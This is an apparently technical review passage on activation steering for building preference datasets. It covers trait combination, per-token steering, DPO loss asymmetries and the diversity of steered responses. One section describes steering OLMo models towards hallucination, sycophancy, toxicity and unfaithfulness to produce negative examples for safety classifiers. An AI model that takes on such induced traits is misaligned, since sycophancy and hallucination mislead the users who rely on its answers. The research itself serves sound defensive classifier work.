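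Gadgil and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the steered text for fluency, repetition and coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. Every average was above 4.5, and the ratings did not differ substantially from those for unsteered text. Moderate steering can therefore fail to improve a response while leaving it fluent. A coherence filter would miss these failures, so finding them requires a judge that can recognise the intended quality.

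### Written style and combined traits

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* directly measures traits in written responses. The researchers extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each preference, they searched two layers and a range of strengths for the setting that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at least 75 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

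Even after this search, some traits barely appeared or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, rhetorical questions and a formal or informal tone worked well in both models, but rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences worked badly. The researchers suggest that steering suits traits that affect the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. This matters for preference data because many quality differences are also local, such as a single wrong step in an otherwise correct proof.

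The results also depended on the task. The researchers had tuned the vectors on general questions, and many traits became much weaker when the models wrote emails or, especially, summaries. A developer should therefore tune the strength on the kind of instructions the dataset will contain.

The researchers got worse results when they combined traits by applying two vectors at once, as the table shows. "Change" is the change in trait expression compared with steering for one trait at a time. Both measures use a scale of 0 to 100.

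| Method of combining | Qwen, change | Qwen, coherence | Llama, change | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Scale to length one and average, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Scale to length one and average, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

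Scaling the vectors to length one and averaging them at layer 20 was the only method that kept both models coherent without losing most of the effect. With four traits, the responses from most methods no longer expressed the traits at all. For the methods that average vectors, this is partly because a fixed multiplier gives each of four vectors half the weight it would give each of two. A larger multiplier might restore some of the effect, but a developer would have to retune it for each number of traits.

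ICON² assigns each instruction to one criterion, which avoids adding vectors together, but a response steered towards honesty isn't also steered towards helpfulness. The "general" direction, which combines many qualities in one vector, did no better on its own than ranking five samples. This result is consistent with traits being difficult to combine but doesn't prove that this is the cause.

### Why a constant push differs from an instruction

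An instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations, but not evenly across tokens. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this by having a model respond under an instruction, then running the same response through the model without the instruction and taking the difference in activations at each token. When they told Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They saw similar patterns for other traits and models.

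Adding the same steering vector at every token can reproduce an instruction's effect only if the instruction always moves activations in the same direction and by the same amount. Suppose an instruction has an effect of 1 on ten tokens out of a hundred and none on the rest. A constant vector with the same average effect would have a strength of 0.1, a tenth of the instruction's effect on those ten tokens. At a strength of 1, it would also disturb the other 90. This may help explain why strong steering damages text before the text fully expresses a trait.

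Heyman and Vandeputte's remedy keeps one direction but computes a separate strength for each token:

strength = max(0, w · h + b)

Here h is the token's activation, and w and b are trained so that the steered activations match those under the instruction. The training examples can be limited to responses that a judge finds coherent and true to the trait. The method reportedly works better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when only highly coherent text is compared, and compares favourably with prompting on two of them.

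Making steering imitate prompting more closely would not clearly improve preference data, because opposing prompts did poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests. Setting the steering strength separately for each token might make the chosen responses more coherent, but it could also bring back the cues and excessive contrast that weak steering reduces.

### What steering cannot add

None of these remedies gives a model knowledge it lacks. ICON² adds the same vectors for every instruction assigned to a criterion, so they can't contain the answer to each question. If the model never learned the name of Xiaomi's latest phone, steering towards honesty can at best make it admit this instead of inventing a name.

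Steering may also help a model use abilities it already has but applies unreliably. This could explain how La Cava and Tagarelli raised scores on school mathematics with a single vector, though their search over settings may account for some of the gain. A fixed vector seems unlikely to supply a missing line of reasoning, but there seems to be no direct test that distinguishes new ability from better use of existing ability.

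Best-of-n is limited to what the model samples, but it can use a judge or an answer key to find a rare success. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, five samples include at least one correct solution 67% of the time. Steering would have to raise the model's accuracy from 20% to 67% to match that with one response. Both methods fail when the model cannot solve the problem at all.

Steering is more promising for qualities that a model can produce but usually doesn't, such as candour. In the sweep, responses steered at 0.1 outscored those steered at −0.01 on 87.2% of instructions. If responses steered at −0.01 are close to ordinary ones, best-of-n would need at least seven samples to beat an ordinary response as often. But the unexplained gap near zero makes this comparison doubtful.

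A developer could try to raise the limit on response quality by training on steered pairs, then steering the improved model to write new ones. Chen and colleagues note that preference data that changes along with the model is untested. DPO might make good behaviour the default and give steering a better starting point, but errors in the steering directions could also build up from round to round.

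### Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

Chen and colleagues conclude from the AlpacaEval 2 results of their sweep that the strength used for the chosen response affects the trained model more than the strength used for the rejected one. Their average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks seem to show the opposite. Raising the positive strength from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the average from 76.9 to 73.2, while changing the negative strength from −0.05 to −0.5 lowered it to 68.8. They don't state whether these scores come from steered or trained models. But the two selected strengths have the same score to three decimals, which suggests that each score comes from a model trained on pairs, with one strength varied and the other held fixed.

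But the mean reward of the rejected responses also fell much more over that range, by 2.7 points compared with 0.9 for the chosen ones. By this rough measure, the chosen response matters somewhat more, since the benchmark average dropped by about 4.2 points for each point of reward lost on the chosen side and 3.0 on the rejected side.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response dominates the loss. In one of their examples, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 adds only ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, to the bracket in the DPO loss. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.1 to 0.04 adds the same amount, and lowering it further adds more, without limit. If the loss falls this way, the probability taken from the rejected response may go to responses outside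 the pair instead of to the chosen one.

The cap on the chosen side matters less for long responses. The log probability of a response with a probability of 1 in 38,000 can rise by up to 10.5, instead of 0.92. Still, Cho and colleagues report that DPO also did not raise the probability of chosen responses enough in a real language model.

Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its current and reference probabilities. This average can't fall to zero, so suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. They report better results than with DPO and two earlier modifications. A developer could use the same loss on steered pairs without changing how the model writes them.

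Rejected responses can dominate the loss even if chosen responses matter more for quality, because a rejected response can strongly affect training even when making it slightly better or worse changes little. Two sets of results fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response affected the win rate far more than that of the rejected one, and Xiao and colleagues found that the quality of the rejected response mattered mainly at the extremes. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, even a mediocre chosen response could help if it was reliably better than the rejected one.

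For ordinary chat models, the evidence therefore favours putting more effort into the chosen response and keeping the rejected one moderately worse. If a developer can check only one steered response per pair, it is better to check the chosen one.

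## How steering affects the diversity of the responses

A preference dataset can contain 100,000 different prompts but only a few kinds of response. If many chosen responses open by praising the question and few rejected ones do, DPO trains the model to open that way whatever the user asks. Steering could make responses too similar in this way because it pushes thousands of them in the same direction.

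### What diversity means and how to measure it

Prompts can vary in topic and task, and ICON² aims for this by having the model write its own instructions. A single response can also be varied by using many different words. Set-level diversity is how much the responses in a dataset differ from one another. For example, a thousand copies of an apology with a rich vocabulary would have almost no set-level diversity.

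Chen and colleagues report no measure of how varied the steered responses are. They describe their instructions as diverse, but they support this with an experiment that compares win rates after training, which also depend on how difficult and realistic the instructions are. Their filter might even make the instructions less diverse, since it keeps only the tenth that score highest along one of four directions.

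N-gram diversity is one of several simple measures. For each sequence length from one to four words, it divides the number of different sequences by the total number, then adds the four fractions, so the maximum is 4. For example, the responses "boil the egg for ten minutes" and "boil the rice for ten minutes", joined into one text, contain 7 different words out of 12, 8 different two-word sequences out of 11, 9 different three-word sequences out of 10 and 9 different four-word sequences out of 9. The total is 0.58 + 0.73 + 0.90 + 1.00 = 3.21.

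Compression ratio is the size of the text before compression divided by its size afterwards. Programs such as gzip replace repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. Some papers report the inverse, so that a higher number means more diversity. Gzip compares text with only about the previous 32,000 characters, so in a large dataset it detects a phrase that recurs every few responses but misses a response that copies one from thousands of responses earlier.

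Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared such measures on news summaries and found that compression ratio captures much the same information as the slower alternatives. They also warn that length distorts the results. Longer texts reuse more words and phrases, so they look less diverse even when the same people wrote them. Full news articles averaging 452 words had an n-gram diversity of 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, had 3.04. Cutting all texts to the same length is a crude but workable remedy.

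These measures do not account for quality. A string of random words would score as extremely diverse, so a rise in diversity is an improvement only if the text stays coherent.

### Why steering or selection might narrow a dataset

Strong steering should reduce a dataset's diversity much more than weak steering. Suppose two unrelated responses have activations of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other and to the steering vector. Their cosine similarity is 0 before steering. Adding the steering vector to both raises it to 0.01 if the vector has length 0.1, to 0.5 if it has length 1, and to 0.8 if it has length 2. The later layers then receive more similar inputs for different prompts and may produce more similar wording.

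Steering could also make the responses more varied. Models tend to repeat certain patterns, such as the same opening sentence, and steering might push them away from those patterns.

Repeated sampling doesn't guarantee variety either. A developer who draws five responses to each prompt keeps only two, the same number that steering produces. If the reward model gives one style higher scores, the responses it selects will tend to have that style for every prompt.

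The samples may also be alike to begin with. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave everyday prompts to 21 language models, sampled responses in sets of four, and checked which values each set represented. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security ahead of individual autonomy. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values.

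*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the selection rule to counter this. For each prompt, it chooses the most unusual of the high-reward responses and rejects the most typical of the low-reward ones. A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if a judge model rates it as unusual. The method needs several candidates per prompt, so it doesn't fit single-pass generation.

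### Steering towards harmful traits

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* provides the most detailed evidence that steering makes responses less diverse. Deshpande and colleagues used steering to generate training examples for safety classifiers. These classifiers need examples of bad responses, which well-behaved models rarely write.

The researchers steered two open models, OLMo-2 7B and 32B, towards hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness (making claims that a supplied document doesn't support). For each trait, they extracted vectors from 128 pairs of examples by four methods. One took the average difference in activations, and another scaled that difference to length one. The other two used directions learned by classifiers, one based on logistic regression and the other on recursive feature machines. They added the vectors at every layer, at ten strengths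 from 0.1 to 1.0. This gave 320 combinations of model, trait, method and strength, and each was used to generate responses of up to 256 tokens to 100 prompts.

Diversity across a set of responses, measured by inverse compression ratio, fell as steering strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and trait, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the 7B model, at +0.73. Variety within a response, measured by roughly how long a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat, also fell in seven of the eight, though barely for unfaithfulness and toxicity.

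A correlation measures how steadily diversity falls as steering strength increases, not how much it falls, so drops of 1% and 50% could both give −0.93. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering harms set-level diversity more than variety within a response, but their correlations don't establish this. The two correlations also come from different kinds of data. For each method, they calculated the within-response correlation from 1,000 individual responses, whose random differences weaken it, and the set-level correlation from only ten values, one for each strength.

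As steering became stronger, responses also mostly got shorter in the 7B model and longer in the 32B model. The researchers cut the responses in each set to the set's median length before measuring compression, but sets with different medians still seem hard to compare. Longer responses may explain part of the apparent loss of diversity in the 32B model. The falls in diversity are more convincing in the 7B model, because shorter responses should have made the sets look more diverse.

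Length drift matters for preference pairs regardless of its effect on diversity, because steering in opposite directions could make the chosen responses consistently longer or shorter than the rejected ones. The drift depended on the model, so the results of a length check on one model may not apply to another.

The 7B model scored higher than the 32B model in 14 of 16 combinations of trait and method, on a combined measure of trait expression, coherence and variety within a response. Its lead was statistically significant in eight combinations, and the 32B model had a significant lead in two. Both models used the same ten steering strengths, but the same strength may steer one model more strongly than the other if their activations differ in length. The comparison also covers only one model family.

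### Whether the steered data was useful

Deshpande and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect each trait in real responses. For the training data, they kept the good examples and replaced the bad ones with text from the 7B model steered at seven strengths from 0.4 to 1.0. As a baseline, they used replacements from the same model prompted for the trait. The table shows how reliably each classifier scored a bad response above a good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

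| Trait | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering beat prompting in 29 of these 112 runs. In a further test on unfaithfulness, which applied steering at one layer instead of all layers, steering beat prompting in 12 of 24 runs. Overall, it did so in 41 of 136 runs, or 30%.

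The best steered result beat prompting for three of the four traits, but the lead for hallucination was only 0.002, and picking the best of 28 runs favours steering. Some of steering's lead may also come from response length, because the prompts limited toxic and sycophantic responses to two sentences, hallucinated ones to five and unfaithful ones to about three, while the steered responses had no such limit.

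### The harmonic-mean rule

To find good settings without training a classifier each time, Deshpande and colleagues recommend combining three scores in a harmonic mean:

3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

Success is how strongly the responses show the trait, as rated by a language model. Coherence is the score from ArmoRM, the reward model that picked the pairs in Chen and colleagues' ranking baseline. A harmonic mean stays low if any one score is low. With success at 0.9, coherence at 0.8 and diversity at 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.53 and the ordinary average is 0.67. With all three at 0.7, both are 0.70.

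The researchers rescale each of these scores so that the lowest value among the settings they compare becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A diversity of 0.3 therefore means that a setting is 30% of the way from the least diverse setting to the most diverse, which could be a tiny difference in the text. The least diverse setting always gets a combined score of 0, however good it is otherwise.

The rule predicts usefulness only weakly. The table gives the correlation between each score and the classifier's performance, over 28 runs per trait.

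| Score | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | −0.77 | −0.41 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| Coherence alone | +0.81 | −0.69 | +0.60 | +0.88 |
| Success and coherence | +0.29 | +0.38 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| With variety within a response | +0.36 | +0.35 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| With inverse compression ratio | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.11 | +0.49 |
| With n-gram diversity | +0.31 | +0.43 | +0.27 | +0.43 |

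The correlations for the full rule, in the last three rows, range from 0.10 to 0.49. Even the highest accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in performance, and eight of the twelve are not statistically significant. Adding compression to success and coherence made no difference for hallucination or sycophancy. Coherence alone predicted performance much better for three traits, but for sycophancy its correlation had the wrong sign. The argument for the full rule is that its correlations were positive for every trait.

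The correlations were much higher in the single-layer test, between 0.62 and 0.65. That test covered only one trait and one extraction method, so the weaker correlations from the main experiment are a better guide to what a developer should expect.

### Steering for low-resource languages

In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin and colleagues found that steering usually made generated text more varied. The text was meant for training small classifiers in 11 languages, including German, Czech, Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese.

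They tried two kinds of vector. A "language" vector is the average activation on text in one language minus the average on text in the other ten. A "quality" vector is the average activation on text written by people minus the average on the same text after two rounds of machine translation through English and Chinese. They added one vector at a single layer, about 21%, 48% or 74% of the way through the model, in two Gemma 2 models and two Llama 3.1 models. The models then wrote reviews with a given sentiment and sentences on a given topic, with or without five examples in the prompt.

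Without examples in the prompt, early-layer steering with the quality vector improved classifiers in 43 of 44 combinations of model and language. The average gain was 2.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the model. These results use the steering strength that performed best on validation data in each case. With one fixed strength per model, steering improved classifiers in 35 of the 44 combinations.

Cegin and colleagues measured lexical diversity as the share of distinct three-character sequences, and embedding diversity as the distance in meaning between texts, as computed by another model. Without examples in the prompt, steering generally raised both, except in Gemma 2 27B. With examples, the results were mixed. The table shows the percentage change the quality vector produced in that setting, averaged over steering strengths.

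| Model | Lexical, early layer | Lexical, middle | Lexical, late | Embedding, early layer | Embedding, middle | Embedding, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +10.8 | +6.0 | +4.2 | +23.1 | +22.2 | +14.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +1.4 | +1.5 | +0.8 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.0 | −17.7 | −11.1 | +1.8 | −44.8 | −30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +8.2 | +10.1 | +1.4 | +15.6 | +12.5 | +0.1 |

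Some of the diversity gained with language vectors probably comes from errors in the text. In Llama 3.1 70B, early-layer steering with a language vector raised embedding diversity by 44% but lowered lexical diversity by 30%. At the steering strengths that worked best for the classifiers, a judge model rated the text about 10% less fluent. The quality vector at the same layer lowered fluency by less than 2%, so its smaller diversity gains are more believable.

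### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice that could matter. The table sets them beside ICON².

| | Deshpande and colleagues | Cegin and colleagues | ICON² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 different ones per setting | One template per label, used repeatedly | 98,000 different ones |
| Goal | A harmful trait | Human-like text or a language | Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or general quality |
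| Layers | All | One | Eleven in the middle |
| Strengths | 0.1 to 1.0 | 1 to 4 (Llama), 25 to 100 (Gemma) | 0.1 and −0.05 |
| Language | English | 11 languages | English |

The prompts seem the most likely explanation. A model that writes 50 positive reviews in Slovak from the same instruction will probably repeat itself, so almost any disturbance can add variety. When every prompt is different, the responses already vary, and steering them all in the same way mainly adds something they have in common. ICON² resembles the study that found a loss of diversity in that its prompts differ. Cegin and colleagues also discarded exact duplicates, which would hide the most extreme loss of diversity.

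The goal of steering could matter nearly as much. Machine translation tends to flatten unusual wording, so a vector that points from translated text to human text may point towards variety. A vector for toxicity or sycophancy represents only one way of behaving. ICON²'s directions are broader, but they don't contrast varied text with uniform text either.

The choice of layer clearly has some effect on diversity. When the prompt contained examples, applying the quality vector to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 7 raised lexical diversity by 14%, while applying it at layer 15 lowered it by 18%. ICON² steers a closely related model at layers 10 to 20. Steering at every layer, as Deshpande and colleagues did, may reduce diversity further because the effects accumulate.

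Strengths are harder to compare, because the same number means different things in different models. The two studies also report different quantities, with one giving the trend as strength increases and the other the average change from unsteered text. Both could be right if weak steering adds variety and stronger steering removes it, in which case ICON²'s small multipliers might do little harm. Language could also affect diversity, since a model may have fewer ways to phrase something in Maltese than in English, but the diversity averages combine all 11 languages and so can't show this.

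Both studies train classifiers, which need varied examples to learn the boundaries between categories. Neither trains a model on preference pairs, as DPO does. DPO learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair, so a loss of diversity could affect it differently.

### How response diversity affects DPO

A proof by Pan and colleagues gives one reason to want variety. If a high-quality response never appears in the preference data, the DPO loss provides no signal that would make the policy model converge on it. A steered dataset in which every honest answer takes the same form would therefore not directly teach the model other good forms. The model could still learn them indirectly, because a change that favours one response also affects similar ones. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings, for example, the trained model went far beyond anything in its data.

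Zhang, Milli and colleagues provide experimental evidence, though about values instead of general quality. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country, while English responses from 21 models matched only 41% of those preferences. They then tried to train models to favour particular values, using DPO and three other methods. All four methods worked poorly when the candidate responses came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models.

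The remedy was to ask one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets that included traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included the priority on security rose from 30% to 53%. All four training methods then learned each tested value better.

The variety that helped was among the responses to a single prompt, along the dimension the researchers wanted to teach. Steering in opposite directions is designed to create that kind of contrast, so this result is not an argument against steering. The experiment does not show what happens when each pair has a clear contrast but the responses to different prompts are all alike.

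Curci and colleagues' work is more relevant to that question. They recovered some lost performance by drawing responses from several models instead of two, expecting the models' tendencies to partly cancel out. Steering a single model doesn't have this advantage. However, using more models also changes response quality, so the gain may not come from diversity alone. There seems to be no direct test of DPO that varies set-level diversity while holding the prompts and response quality fixed.

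The DPO loss suggests that it matters whether the chosen and rejected responses lose diversity in the same way. If steering makes a phrase equally common on both sides, the loss does little to push the model towards or away from it. ICON² steers the two sides in opposite directions, so they may end up with different repeated patterns. Suppose a phrase appears in 12% of the chosen responses and 9% of the rejected ones. If we treat the phrase as a whole response, the simplified formula from Pan and colleagues with β = 0.1 would multiply its weight by (12/9)^10, or about 18, before rescaling. A developer should therefore measure diversity separately for the chosen and rejected responses, and compare each set with unsteered responses to the same prompts, cut to the same number of words.
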